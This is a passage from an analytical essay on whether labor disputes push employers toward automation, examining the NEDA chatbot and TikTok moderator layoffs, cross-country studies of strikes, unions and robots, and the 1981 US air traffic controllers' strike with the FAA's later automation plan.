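Cass changed Tessa's software while NEDA's experienced associates were still working, and their job was to supervise volunteers, not Tessa. These facts don't support the conclusion that Tessa became dangerous because NEDA dismissed the associates. The failure arose in NEDA's relationship with its vendor, and it could have happened at a charity with no labor dispute.

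The helpline's closure would have removed the people users could turn to when Tessa gave a bad answer, and in the meantime it sent more users to Tessa. The associates might also have made good testers. NEDA did invite the helpline's volunteers to test the chatbot, but only as it was taking away the work they had signed up for. One volunteer, Faith Fischetti, tried Tessa on her own after learning of the closure, and it gave her links unrelated to her questions. People with the right experience could therefore spot problems within minutes, but publicity about the dispute was what eventually led someone to examine the chatbot.

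### TikTok's moderators in London

TikTok's trust and safety team in London removed violent, sexual and otherwise harmful videos from the platform. Hundreds of its members belonged to the Communication Workers Union, and a vote on union recognition was due to begin on August 29, 2025. On August 22, TikTok announced redundancies (layoffs).

The union responded the same day. CWU's *Tiktok Moderator Redundancies “Union Busting” And “Putting Millions At Risk”* (2025) lists the members' complaints, which included stress, unclear pay scales and the quality of the AI used in moderation. So some of the workers at risk of dismissal had criticized the system that was to take over more of their work. This means TikTok was losing people willing to report the system's faults, though it doesn't prove retaliation.

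The redundancy process began days before the vote, and about 400 people had lost their jobs by Christmas, according to TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege ‘Union Busting’* (2026). Some later reports mistakenly say that the workers had already lost their jobs before the vote. Two moderators sent TikTok a legal letter in December. In January 2026, lawyers filed an employment tribunal claim for three former employees, alleging unfair dismissal and breaches of trade union law. TikTok called the case "baseless" and said that the cuts were part of a global reorganization that made use of new technology. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, November 2026) described the dismissed workers as still fighting back.

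The workers' main evidence, apart from the date, is that TikTok seemed to change its plans suddenly. *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London* (2025), a press release from Foxglove, the nonprofit supporting the claim, contrasts the August announcement with TikTok's plans from earlier that year. In June, TikTok had announced that its UK workforce would grow by more than 500 jobs, to 3,000. Internal documents from May included plans for human moderation in London until at least the end of 2025, and said that some categories of content needed human judgment.

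These documents are weaker evidence than Foxglove claims. Its head of legal said TikTok had promised hundreds more moderators, but the quoted sentence from the company's announcement is about the whole UK workforce, which could grow while the moderation team shrank. The plan to keep moderators until at least the end of 2025 is also compatible with dismissing them just before Christmas. The remark about human judgment is more awkward for TikTok, because it suggests the company did not think in May that its software could do all of the work.

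TikTok probably began planning to cut 400 jobs before it knew the date of the vote. But the London staff had been organizing for about three years, according to the union, so the company had plenty of time to consider the union in its plans.

### Berlin, Dublin and Asia

TikTok's other offices provide a comparison that NEDA's case lacks. In Berlin, TikTok planned the job cuts first. It intended to close its trust and safety team there and hand the work to AI and contractors, and the moderators went on strike in response in July 2025, a month before the London announcement. Moderators in Dublin also reported that their jobs were at risk, according to a Sky News report carried by Radio Royal. In 2026 TikTok made further cuts in Dublin and in Asia, again with no recognition vote pending.

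The recognition vote in London cannot explain TikTok's cuts in places that had no such vote. Those cuts make it more likely that TikTok would have reduced its London team at some point anyway, but they leave open whether the vote affected the date or whether TikTok would otherwise have kept part of the team. The cuts in Berlin also do not show that TikTok was indifferent to unions, since the staff there were organized enough to strike.

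A smaller group at TikTok in London, the content quality analysts, trained outsourced moderators abroad and checked their work. They were outside the group that was due to vote, but some had openly supported the union. According to Foxglove's *UK TikTok hit with second union-busting lawsuit in two months*, TikTok told the analysts in September 2025 to apply for places in a new team, with almost the same duties plus an "AI element". Union members applied, but only non-members got places. TikTok then dismissed the remaining 11 analysts, all union members. On February 2, *TikTok facing second union busting lawsuit in the UK* (Cloete, 2026) reported that four of them had brought a claim.

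If this account is accurate, chance is a poor explanation. Suppose the team had only 14 people, 11 of them union members, and TikTok filled three places at random. The probability that all three would go to non-members is 1 in 364. The real number of places might be different, some of the 11 may not have applied, and managers don't choose at random. Cost can explain why a company wants fewer analysts, but not why it keeps only non-members. The managers may have had lawful reasons for their choices, which the tribunal would have to examine. Still, this is the most direct evidence of retaliation in any of these cases, because the people being compared did the same job in the same office.

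The analysts also matter for safety because they were the ones who would notice if a contractor's moderators were making mistakes. TikTok dismissed them while giving contractors more work.

### Where the London work went

AI took over only part of the moderators' work. The Independent reported that the 400 roles would go to TikTok's other European offices and to outside companies. Wootton-Cane's *Why UK TikTok employees are considering legal action as whistleblowers speak out* reports that moderators also showed a reporter job advertisements for Morocco on TikTok's internal platform. TikTok replied that it has trust and safety staff in a variety of locations. Lower wages abroad would give TikTok a reason to move the work even if no one in London had joined a union, but neither side has published the costs that would show how much it saved.

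TikTok defended the change by saying that automated systems removed 91% of the content that broke its rules, and that AI tools had reduced moderators' exposure to graphic material by 76% over a year. The reduced exposure is a real benefit, given what the work involves. According to Elton, the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection.

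The automated share can rise even when users are less safe, because it counts only the videos TikTok removed. Suppose people post 100 harmful videos, and the software removes 60 and moderators remove 6. The automated share is 91%, and 34 harmful videos stay online. If TikTok dismisses all its moderators and changes nothing else, the automated share rises to 100% and 40 stay online. TikTok's actual increase from 91% to 97% may reflect better software, fewer moderators, or a different way of counting.

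The moderators who spoke to Wootton-Cane said the software wrongly flagged fingers held in the shape of a gun and mistook stains on a wall for blood. They said it also missed comments that used emojis as an agreed code for banned content. A moderator who follows such a code from week to week has tacit safety knowledge that a replacement in another country may take a while to acquire.

The London team's oversight had limits, however. Foxglove says moderators often had as little as six seconds to decide on a video, and one told Wootton-Cane that her target was once 1,200 videos a day. The workers themselves said they could not do the job properly at that speed. Software might do as well as an exhausted person with six seconds per video. The better argument for keeping experienced moderators is that they could handle the difficult cases if TikTok gave them the time.

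Determining whether the cuts harmed users would require data on how many harmful videos people saw before and after, ideally compared with a country where TikTok kept its moderators. When British MPs asked TikTok how it would keep users safe, the company said the evidence showed the cuts would make moderation more effective, but it did not share its data or its risk assessment, according to MLex's *UK committee accuses TikTok of secrecy about AI use in content moderation* (2025). The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called this "deeply concerning" in Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). TikTok's failure to share its data does not prove that the cuts harmed users. So far, the claims that the cuts made TikTok more dangerous and that they made it safer both rest on statements from people with a stake in the answer.

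### Contractors for Meta and Google

People often mention two other layoffs alongside these cases, but AI was not the stated reason for either.

Telus, a Canadian outsourcing company, employed people in Barcelona to moderate content for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In 2025 it dismissed 2,062 of them after Meta ended the contract, and Meta said that it had moved the work to other sites. A client can thus remove a whole workforce by changing suppliers, without automating the work. TBIJ (2025), a British investigative newsroom, reported that 15 Telus moderators in Turkey had gone to court over alleged retaliation, and that their union said the company had fired them for organizing. Telus said that it had dismissed them for misconduct, poor performance or staff reductions. The reasons the companies gave in these two cases did not include AI.

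In 2025, the Google contractor GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 people who rated and improved the answers of Google's AI products. The layoffs came during a conflict over pay and working conditions. Workers said they had heard only that the project was winding down. They suspected that AI was part of the reason, since their ratings could help train a system to rate answers automatically. That is plausible, and it would mean the workers had helped train their own replacement. But neither the conflict nor the suspicion shows that such a system had taken over their work by the time they were laid off.

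### What the cases have in common

| Case | Order of events | Employer's stated reason | Who did the work afterwards | Most useful evidence on motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEDA helpline, 2023 | Request for recognition, union vote, closure | Rising demand, legal risk and long waits | Nobody at NEDA, which withdrew Tessa before the helpline had fully closed | Tessa was in use before the dispute, but no dated decision to close the helpline is public |
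| TikTok, London, 2025 | Long union campaign, redundancies, planned vote a week later | Global reorganization and better technology | AI, other European offices and contractors | Cuts at sites without a vote, but also the alleged rejection of every union member who applied for the new team |
| TikTok, Berlin, 2025 | Planned layoffs, then a strike | Reorganization of moderation | AI and contractors | The plan came before the strike |
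| Telus, Barcelona, 2025 | Meta ended its contract, then layoffs | Loss of the contract | Other sites working for Meta | The decision began with the client |
| GlobalLogic, 2025 | Conflict over pay and conditions, then layoffs | The project was winding down | Not established | Workers' suspicions about automated rating |

There is no good evidence in any of these cases that an AI system took over all the work of the people who had organized. NEDA stopped providing the service, TikTok gave much of the work to other people, and Meta moved it. This counts against the idea that disputes push employers into full automation, at least with the AI of 2023 to 2025. It fits somewhat better with the idea that AI makes a closure or transfer easier to announce, because adopting new technology sounds better than moving jobs to cheaper countries.

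The bigger problem is that journalists and unions reported these cases because they looked like retaliation. A list of suspicious layoffs would leave out disputes that ended without automation, which rarely become stories about AI. For example, staff at the National Abortion Hotline in the United States held a 24-hour strike over their employer's refusal to accept protections against AI, and afterwards ratified a contract that included some, according to their union, CWA.

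Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 groups of workers organize in a year, and that 2% of all employers announce some kind of automation in any given month, whatever their workers do. About 20 of those groups would then hear such an announcement within a month of organizing, by coincidence. Twenty cases like NEDA's would look like overwhelming evidence that employers automate in response to organizing, even though the announcements in this example have nothing to do with it.

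The list can also understate how often employers use automation against organized workers, because it omits those that retaliate quietly, settle on condition that nobody talks, or only threaten to automate. NEDA's case became public partly because the charity had to email its volunteers, who could forward the message to a reporter. Nobody has counted how often automation has followed labor disputes, and even that count would have to be compared with the rate at similar employers that had no dispute.

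## Statistics across firms and countries: do strikes and unions predict automation?

Several studies have examined whether places with more labor disputes or stronger unions adopted more industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) collects sales figures that, according to Presidente, cover virtually all the robots in use worldwide. Researchers can compare these figures with records of strikes, union membership and labor law. If disputes lead employers to automate, robots should spread faster where workers strike more.

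### Strikes and robots

The most direct test is *The robots strike back* (2026), a study in the journal *Transfer* of 14 European countries from 1992 to 2017. It found no conclusive evidence that strikes on their own predict the use of robots. More strikes were associated with more automation in countries with liberal labor relations, which leave most matters to individual employers and workers, but with slower automation in countries with more regulated and cooperative systems.

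A weak average effect can therefore hide strong reactions. Suppose strikes raise robot purchases by 10% in one group of countries and lower them by 10% in another group of the same size. A study that pooled the groups would find no average effect, even though employers in both had responded.

Worker voice might explain the finding in regulated countries, where a strike damages cooperation. Holdup might explain it in liberal countries, where employers have fewer obligations to consult anyone and can dismiss people more easily. But few European countries have liberal labor relations (Britain and Ireland are the usual examples), so the finding for liberal countries probably rests on less evidence. Anything else unusual about those few countries could produce the same pattern.

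Presidente, who developed the holdup model, also tested the effect of strikes and got a different result. He took strike records from the years just before 1995 for five broad industries: agriculture, mining, utilities, construction and manufacturing. He then looked at where robots spread fastest between 1995 and 2013 as they became cheaper. Because he had robot prices for only a few countries, he used the US price of semiconductors as a substitute.

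In industries where the number of workers who had gone on strike was one standard deviation above average, a 10% fall in the semiconductor price was associated with about 23 more new robots a year. Among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the figure was about 60, or 14% of average annual sales. The strikes took place before the period studied, which makes it less likely that the robots caused them.

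However, Presidente counted robots, not robots per worker, which could create a misleading result. Suppose one country has ten times as many factory workers as another, and in both countries the same proportion of workers strike and firms add one robot per thousand workers. The larger country would have ten times as many strikers and ten times as many new robots, even if the strikes had no effect. Presidente allows for size by subtracting each industry's average number of robots, but a large industry's count will still grow by more each year.

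Presidente tried four measures of strikes, and the only one that adjusts for size, days lost per worker, showed no relationship with robots. He suspects that this measure is inaccurate. It may be, but one would also expect this result if the other three measures partly reflect the size of the industry. His test is too fragile to refute the Transfer study. Both studies could also be right, because Presidente estimated one average effect and did not let it vary with a country's labor relations.

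### Unions, labor law and sunk costs

Presidente's main evidence is about workers' bargaining power, whether or not they use it to strike. Countries with similar income levels differ greatly in how many robots they use. In car manufacturing, Ireland had 5 robots per thousand employees, the Netherlands had 40, and Belgium, France, Japan and South Korea had about 100. The United States used fewer robots per manufacturing employee in 2013 than most other OECD countries. Robot prices don't vary enough between countries to explain these differences.

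In a 2020 version of his study, Presidente compared robot growth in 53 countries with their labor institutions in 1994, including union density, the share of workers who belong to a union. Among OECD countries, a density 25 percentage points higher, roughly the gap between the United States and Italy, was associated with 0.3 more robots per thousand workers after 18 years. The OECD average in 2013 was 0.8. Depending on the measure, labor institutions accounted for 10% to 34% of the differences between countries, somewhat less than population aging did.

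With so few countries, it is hard to separate the effects of labor institutions from those of other national differences. Japan fits poorly with any simple version of the theory, because union agreements cover well under 20% of its workers, yet its car plants are among the most automated.

Comparing industries within the same country avoids much of this problem. Holdup theory predicts that employers facing powerful workers will adopt robots mainly where they cannot resell their equipment. To measure how hard equipment is to resell, Presidente used each US industry's purchases of second-hand equipment in 1994, reasoning that industries with specialized or immovable equipment buy little of it used. Car making and chemicals had the highest sunk costs by this measure, and construction had the lowest. He then compared 18 industries in the OECD countries other than the United States.

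Full constitutional protection of labor rights, compared with none, was associated with more new robots in industries with high sunk costs. In an industry with sunk costs one standard deviation above average, the increase was larger than in an average industry by 0.23 robots per thousand workers a year. This difference is substantial, because the average industry added only 0.47. The corresponding difference for an index of how strongly the law supports employee representation was 0.40. Union density made no clear difference, except when Presidente measured sunk costs by an industry's investment relative to its output.

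Total investment per worker was about 26% lower in high-sunk-cost industries where the constitution protected labor rights, as the model predicts. Most of this investment goes on equipment that needs people to run it. The result counts against the idea that these industries bought more machinery of every kind.

Presidente warns that his results may not show cause and effect. Industry averages hide differences between firms and are consistent with other explanations, including that workers' representatives help employers automate. Van Overbeke, in *Conflict or cooperation* (2023), found a similar correlation in 25 OECD countries between 1993 and 2017 but interpreted it as a result of such help. Countries with more cooperative institutions had more robots, and those institutions also seemed to influence how much industries automated during recessions.

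### Employee representation inside the workplace

Data on individual workplaces can show whether robots are used where workers have representation. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, used a 2019 survey of managers at more than 20,000 European establishments. About a quarter of the establishments had a union, works council or similar body, and 7% used robots.

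After adjustment for country and industry, robots were 7 percentage points more common in establishments where workers had representation. Adjusting for the establishment's size, age and ownership removed most of this gap, and further adjustments left 1.4 points. The adjusted gap was 3.8 points for digital tools that analyze data, which 45% of establishments used.

Belloc and colleagues then tested whether conflict could explain the remaining gap. When they accounted for whether each establishment had experienced a strike, a work-to-rule or a demonstration in the previous three years, the gap in robot use stayed at 1.4 points. Strikes therefore do not seem to explain why workplaces with representation have more robots.

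Strikes may still have an effect. Among establishments without representation, those with recent industrial action were 2.1 percentage points more likely to use robots, but the margin of error runs from about 3 points less likely to 7 points more likely. Only 7% of establishments used robots overall, so the top of that range would mean that industrial action roughly doubled robot use. The survey also didn't record when establishments bought their robots, so some may be older than the strikes.

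An earlier version of the study, *Robots and Worker Voice* (2020), also used managers' descriptions of their relations with employees. Establishments whose managers did not call these relations good were 1.9 percentage points less likely to use robots. This fits the worker-voice theory better than the idea that employers automate to defeat a hostile workforce.

The survey also asked how much influence representatives had over particular decisions. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more common robots were in establishments with representation than in similar ones without it. It covers only establishments where managers had decided on the matter in the previous three years.

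| Decisions about | Representatives had little or no influence | Representatives had moderate or great influence |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Work organization | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Working time | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Dismissals | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The figures of 0.9 and 0.5 are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Belloc and colleagues conclude that representatives make automation easier by helping to arrange retraining and new schedules. The row on dismissals fits this view less well, because robots were also more common where representatives had a strong say over layoffs. One would expect that if employers used machines to avoid hiring people they could not easily dismiss. For training, cause and effect may also be reversed, since new machines create a need for it and give representatives more to negotiate about.

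To better isolate the effect of worker representation, the researchers used an Italian law that gives workers the right to set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 employees. Firms just above and just below this size should be similar in most other ways, although the researchers had to account for some other labor rules that also change at the threshold. Representation raised investment in advanced digital tools by 6 percentage points and had no clear effect on robots. Firms above the threshold also reported more training and showed no sign of job losses.

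The Italian results varied with the statistical method and the type of technology, and they come from small firms, which are a poor guide to how a carmaker would respond to a powerful union. They still count against the view that representation generally holds back new technology.

### What works councils change once robots arrive

Robot adoption is a separate question from whether workers keep their jobs. In *Organized Labor Versus Robots*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) found that works councils in German plants reduced job separations, which include voluntary departures as well as dismissals, during automation. The effect was strongest where the firm could easily have replaced its workers. Works councils also prevented wage losses among the workers whose jobs were easiest to automate, but limited earnings gains for employees outside production.

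Plants with works councils provided more training when they adopted robots and had higher productivity afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the councils merely protected unnecessary jobs. But German employees decide whether to elect a works council, so plants with one may differ in other ways, such as having better managers or more stable orders.

The results suggest that a plant with a works council might automate and still keep more of the people who know its hazards. Productivity figures can't show whether those people prevented accidents.

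Belloc and colleagues cite research by Genz and colleagues that found German plants with works councils used less digital technology, except where many employees did physically demanding work. Workers may welcome a machine that lifts heavy parts but object to software that records how fast they work.

### When robots weaken unions

Robots can also affect unions, which makes the correlations harder to interpret. Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025) collected figures on union density by region and industry in 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018. Density fell in regions more exposed to robots, but it did not clearly fall within the industries adopting them. The decline came from jobs moving from heavily unionized industries to less unionized ones.

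In an invented example, a region has 100 factory workers, 40% of them in unions, and 100 service workers, 10% of them in unions, so its overall union density is 25%. Robots then replace 50 factory workers, who find service jobs. If density stays at 40% in factories and 10% in services, the region's overall density still falls to 17.5%. IZA World of Labor's *Robots, restructuring, and union retreat* notes that interest in collective action continues despite the decline in union membership.

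If robots reduce union membership, places that automated heavily will tend to have fewer union members, even if strong unions were the reason they automated. Simply comparing union membership with automation would then underestimate the effect of unions on automation. Presidente raises this possibility and adds that the threat of automation can discourage workers from joining a union. He tried to avoid the problem by predicting union membership from a country's legal tradition, which recent robots could not have changed. This gave larger estimates of the effect, but he acknowledges that it does not remove every source of bias.

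Strike records can be misleading in the same way. A region might automate after bitter strikes in the 1980s and have few union members or strikes by 2010. Someone who looked only at the later years would see many robots and little conflict, and might conclude that peaceful labor relations had encouraged automation. Presidente reduces this problem by using earlier strikes, although employers could have started automating before his records begin.

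### Moving the work instead

An employer that wants to avoid a union may be able to move the work elsewhere instead of automating it. In *Unionization, Employer Opposition, and Establishment Closure*, Wang and Young found that US establishments where workers voted to unionize later employed fewer people and were more likely to close. The effects were larger in firms with several plants, and employment at those firms' other plants rose after a union victory.

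That last result suggests that some of the work moved to other plants. A firm with a single plant can automate, but it can't shift production elsewhere within the firm. If employers had mainly responded to unions by automating, there would be less reason to expect a large difference between single-plant and multi-plant firms, or growth at the other plants. TikTok recently shifted work in a similar way when it transferred moderation from London to other offices.

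A fall in employment after a union vote is therefore poor evidence of automation. Studies that count only robots may also miss much of how employers respond to a dispute. An employer can lose as much experience by moving the work as by automating it, because a plant that closes loses all its staff.

Closures could also distort the results of the European survey, which covered only establishments still open in 2019. If unionized plants without modern equipment had closed more often than other plants, the surviving unionized plants would have more robots than average, even without unions encouraging or provoking employers to buy them.

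### From robots to AI

The robots in these studies are machines that move in three or more axes, most of them mechanical arms. Car manufacturing accounts for almost half of the robots in OECD countries. The IFR's figures do not include chatbots or programs that remove videos. The link between sunk costs and automation also may not hold for rented AI.

The European survey's question about data analysis comes closest to measuring AI. *Robots and Worker Voice* described data analysis tools as "software-based artificial intelligence". In the published version, Belloc and colleagues call them advanced digital tools and acknowledge that managers may have understood the question very broadly. A manager whose company used ordinary software to study its sales could have answered yes. The survey also predates the language models that can now do much of the work of call centers and offices.

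Researchers can also infer little about an individual employer's motives from industry averages. An industry can have many strikes and many new robots even if the strikes were at one company and a competitor bought the robots. The competitor might have wanted to avoid a strike of its own or needed more capacity to serve the struck company's customers.

None of the tests of whether strikes lead to robots includes the United States. The Transfer study and the workplace survey cover Europe, and Presidente excluded the United States because he used its semiconductor prices to track the cost of robots. This is a serious gap because, if the pattern in the Transfer study holds outside Europe, the United States, with its lightly regulated labor relations, should be one of the places where strikes are most likely to lead to automation.

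## A historical test: US air traffic control after the 1981 strike

Those tests don't include the United States, but one well-documented US case combined a labor dispute, the sudden loss of most experienced staff and a large automation program. In August 1981 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, lost about two-thirds of its controllers. Five months later it published a plan to automate much of their work. Public investigators began examining safety within weeks of the strike, whereas outsiders have had almost no safety data from the recent AI cases.

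### The strike and how the FAA kept planes flying

Controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart. Each watches a block of airspace, called a sector, on radar and tells pilots by radio when to turn, climb or descend. Their union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), asked for a $10,000 raise, a 32-hour week and better pensions. Federal employees had no right to strike. When the controllers walked out on August 3, President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed those who stayed out. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, *Air Traffic Control System*, about 11,400 of the 17,272 controllers left, and airlines could fly only 75% to 83% of their earlier schedule.

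The FAA had prepared for a strike for at least two years. *Technology as Strikebreaker* (Hamlin, 1985) describes how the agency put about 3,000 supervisors, just over 1,000 managers, and about 800 military controllers on full-time control work. Staff worked 60-hour weeks in August. The FAA also closed 70 low-traffic towers, merged sectors, and used flow control, a computerized system, to spread flights evenly through the day. Computers helped break the strike by making the workload lighter and more even, but they did not take over the controllers' jobs.

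The loss of experience was greater than the drop in headcount. Before the strike, 13,205 controllers could work every position in their area, according to *Aviation Safety* (1986), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. About 3,400 remained afterwards, a loss of roughly three-quarters.

### Three studies of safety

NTSB investigators surveyed 45 facilities in August and September 1981 and interviewed about 220 controllers and supervisors. They concluded that the FAA had not compromised any basic procedure and that the system could still operate safely. Part of their evidence came from a confidential reporting program run by NASA. In August 1981 the program received 24 reports of operational errors (aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow), down from 54 in August 1980. In September it received 21, down from 52 a year earlier.

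The investigators also collected reports from the FAA, the union and two other organizations, in which 73% of the errors and near-collisions occurred in the first two weeks of the strike. This suggested to NTSB that the makeshift workforce had contributed to them. However, many of those who stayed believed that "the stress walked out on August 3", and morale among them was high.

A second study, *Impact of Air Traffic Controllers' Strike on the Safety of National Airspace System*, was done for the government and analyzed weekly counts of operational errors between January 1980 and July 1982. Its statistical model let each week's count depend on earlier weeks, so a short run of bad weeks would not look like a lasting change. Errors were lower relative to traffic after the strike, both around airports and at the centers that handle planes between them.

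The third study, *A Preliminary Analysis of the Impact of the PATCO Strike on Airline Safety* (Cunningham and Davis, 1987), compared average yearly accidents in 1975–80 with those in 1981–84. Among large scheduled airlines, accidents fell from 22.3 a year to 18.3 and fatal accidents rose from 2.7 to 3.0, but neither change was statistically significant. Commuter airlines became safer on every measure.

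The commuter result probably has little to do with the strike, because the improvement began before it. Hamlin's figures show the rate falling from 4.68 commuter accidents per 100,000 flying hours in 1978 to 3.23 in 1980 and 1.23 in 1983. Cunningham and Davis's commuter table lists more fatal accidents than total accidents, so some of its numbers must be wrong.

Airline accidents are also too rare to reveal much about controllers. If controllers' mistakes contributed to one accident in ten, doubling those mistakes would raise the yearly total from about 22 to 24. The total varied from 15 to 25 between 1978 and 1981, so nobody could have detected such a change from four years of data.

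### Why recorded errors could fall without better control

An operational error involves a pair of aircraft, and the number of pairs falls faster than the number of planes. Ten planes in the same airspace form 45 possible pairs. Cutting traffic by 20%, to eight planes, leaves 28 pairs, a drop of 38%. A 30% cut removes 53% of the pairs, which is close to the drop in NASA's reports. The NTSB gave lighter traffic, down 20% to 30% at many facilities, as the most obvious reason for that drop.

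Dividing errors by traffic, as the second study did, only partly corrects for this. In the example, eight planes still have 22% fewer pairs per plane than ten. The FAA also increased the distance between aircraft, which should have reduced errors further. The merged sectors, however, would have increased errors because they gave each controller more airspace to watch.

A better study might have compared centers that lost most of their controllers with centers that lost few. None of the three studies did this, and it would have been difficult because the FAA moved airspace from the worst-hit centers to the others.

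Underreporting is a more serious problem for the error counts. The NTSB returned in late 1982, visited 51 facilities and interviewed about 350 people. *Safety Recommendation(s) A-83-35 through -43* describes how investigators compared radar and voice recordings with the official files and found aircraft that had come too close together without anyone reporting it. Controllers had to report themselves or a colleague, and discipline was the likely result. Supervisors who might have noticed errors were directing traffic nearly full-time. Many of the specialists who set up the recording equipment were also directing traffic, so only 46% of one group of radar facilities were recording their data.

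The NTSB concluded that the error statistics were "of no real value" until reporting was complete. The strike had reduced the FAA's escalation capacity, including its ability to find out how much safety had suffered.

Controllers also failed to report errors before the strike, so underreporting distorts the comparison only if it got worse afterward. Hamlin suggests that it did, because PATCO members had wanted to show that the system was unsafe, while controllers who stayed may have wanted to protect its reputation. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-81-154 through -156* (1981) noted that some working controllers did not know NASA's program existed. But Pels (1995), in *The Pressures of PATCO*, points out that in 1979 the FAA ended a guarantee of immunity for people who reported errors, and that reports then fell. If so, the 1980 figures were already too low, which makes the further decline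 after the strike harder to dismiss.

The three studies are good evidence that an organization can lose most of its experienced staff without an immediate disaster if it reduces the workload and has qualified people to step in, but they are weak evidence that the lost experience did not matter.

### Experience and fatigue later in the 1980s

The lighter workload did not last. In its follow-up, the NTSB found that traffic had returned to about its earlier level with about half the earlier workforce. It still found no significant rise in accidents attributed to air traffic control but considered the margin of safety too small. Many new controllers had learned the job in light traffic, and the FAA still had no program for detecting fatigue.

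GAO's figures show that experience returned slowly. The traffic figures in the table cover January to June at the 74 major facilities GAO studied.

| | Before the strike | 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully qualified controllers | 13,205 | 8,315 |
| Controllers in training | 3,039 | 4,217 |
| Overtime hours per year | 377,000 | 908,000 |
| Aircraft operations in six months | 26 million | Over 28 million |

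GAO also sent questionnaires to about 4,500 controllers, 1,000 supervisors and the managers of those facilities, and 75% replied. Among controllers who worked radar, 70% believed they had to handle too much traffic at peak times. Supervisors thought this was true of 38% of their controllers, and facility managers thought it was true of 4%. Controllers had a reason to overstate the problem because they wanted more colleagues, but supervisors had less reason to. A gap this wide suggests that the people who could act on the concerns either did not hear them or did not believe them.

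Training was weakest in the skills that depend most on experience. Controllers and supervisors criticized the teaching of emergency procedures, backup systems, holding patterns and control in bad weather. Trainees took four to five years to qualify fully before the strike and about half that afterwards. The FAA said the old timetable reflected promotion rules more than the time needed to learn the job. But one controller who had been fully qualified for only eight months told GAO they had to train a second student despite objecting.

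In January 1982, the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent organization, judged the system as safe as before the strike. About four years later, when GAO asked it to review the new findings, it concluded that the system no longer provided the same level of safety. This was a judgment about working conditions, not a count of errors, and most respondents to GAO's survey still rated safety as adequate or better. The strike was also not the only source of strain, since airline deregulation had created sharper traffic peaks. GAO reported in *Aviation Safety* (1989) that eight years after the dismissals, staff were still reporting controller shortages, excessive overtime and inadequate training.

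### The plan to automate control

In January 1982, the FAA released its National Airspace System Plan, which proposed replacing old computers, merging facilities and automating much of the work. *Improving the Air Traffic Control System* (Lewis 1983), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, put the plan's cost at $10.7 billion and the expected savings in operating and maintenance costs at $24 billion by 2000. The FAA's authorized staff would fall from 37,122 to 23,500. If the plan achieved only half the expected savings, the government would spend more than it saved.

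The central project was the Advanced Automation System, a new set of computers and controller workstations. The FAA planned to add software called AERA, which would find conflicts between flight paths and eventually resolve them. *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* (Nelson, 2024), a memoir by an analyst who worked on both projects, explains that the final version would have eliminated the job of sector controller and had people supervise the automation instead.

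Experts questioned this arrangement from the start. In its *Review of the FAA 1982 National Airspace System Plan* (1982), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported doubts about whether people could intervene effectively when such a system failed. In a report from the same year, quoted by Pels, the research organization RAND warned that the better AERA worked, the more complacent its supervisors might become. RAND proposed a design in which controllers used automated tools but stayed involved from minute to minute.

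The FAA never got far enough with the Advanced Automation System to find out who was right. By 1992 the system's estimated cost had doubled and its schedule had slipped by six years, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control*. GAO's *Advanced Automation System* (1994) attributed these problems to an overambitious plan, weak oversight of software development and changing requirements. In May 1994 the FAA canceled some parts of the system and scaled down others. It had spent about $2.6 billion, and GAO later classed $1.5 billion of that as wasted.

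Nelson adds that even the projected savings were doubtful. His team calculated that new displays and processors would raise maintenance costs. Merging facilities could reduce the number of controllers but would raise the pay of those who remained, because pay depended on a facility's traffic. He judged the net effect on the FAA's staffing and maintenance costs "at best neutral", with most of the benefits going to airlines through shorter routes. Nelson regretted the cancellation, so he had no obvious reason to play down the savings, but he was recalling the analysis decades later.

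The country still relies on human controllers and has too few of them. Georgia Tech's *National Report Urges FAA to Overhaul Air Traffic Controller Hiring and Training* (2025) reports that 19 of the largest facilities had 15% fewer controllers than they needed, mainly because of low hiring after 2013.

### Did the strike cause the automation?

The idea of automating air traffic control predated the strike. One of Nelson's colleagues showed him a 1973 report that anticipated the final version of AERA, and before the walkout a Senate committee had raised the issue of replacing the FAA's computers. OTA thought forecasts of rapid traffic growth had largely driven the 1982 plan's technology and schedule. The plan would also have cut flight service stations from 317 to 61. Their staff briefed pilots and did not control traffic, so the cuts extended well beyond the strikers' jobs.

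The new technology also came too late to replace the strikers. The FAA expected to introduce the Advanced Automation System in stages starting in 1991, and Hamlin found that controllers in 1985 were using essentially the same equipment as before the strike. In the meantime, the FAA replaced the strikers with other people, and about 13,400 candidates had entered its training academy by November 1985.

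Pels argues that the FAA saw automation as a way to stop depending on skilled controllers. Some of her evidence is thin, such as a trade magazine's editorial about replacing dismissed workers with "computers and black boxes". Her better evidence is that the FAA favored AERA even though RAND had described an alternative that kept controllers involved. This choice fits the theory that managers automate to gain control over the work. However, the plan depended financially on employing fewer people, so the FAA could have preferred AERA for budget reasons alone.

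The strike may have led the FAA to broaden its plan. An FAA analysis from January 1982 supported upgrading the computers at the ten centers running short of capacity. The plan, released at about the same time, called for replacing the computers at all 20 centers to raise productivity and reliability as well as capacity. OTA did not find the FAA's reasons for the change persuasive. The FAA had just learned during the strike that it could run the system with fewer controllers, which might explain the broader plan. Its traffic forecasts, which had often been too high, might also explain it.

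The strike also made staff cuts easier. In 1983 the FAA had about 3,400 fewer employees than Congress had authorized, a gap that Lewis attributed to the strike. This gap equaled a quarter of the reduction the FAA planned to make by 2000. PATCO, which would probably have fought the remaining cuts, had lost its right to represent controllers in October 1981. The strike probably helped the FAA justify, and perhaps enlarge, a program it would have pursued anyway.

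### What carries over to AI

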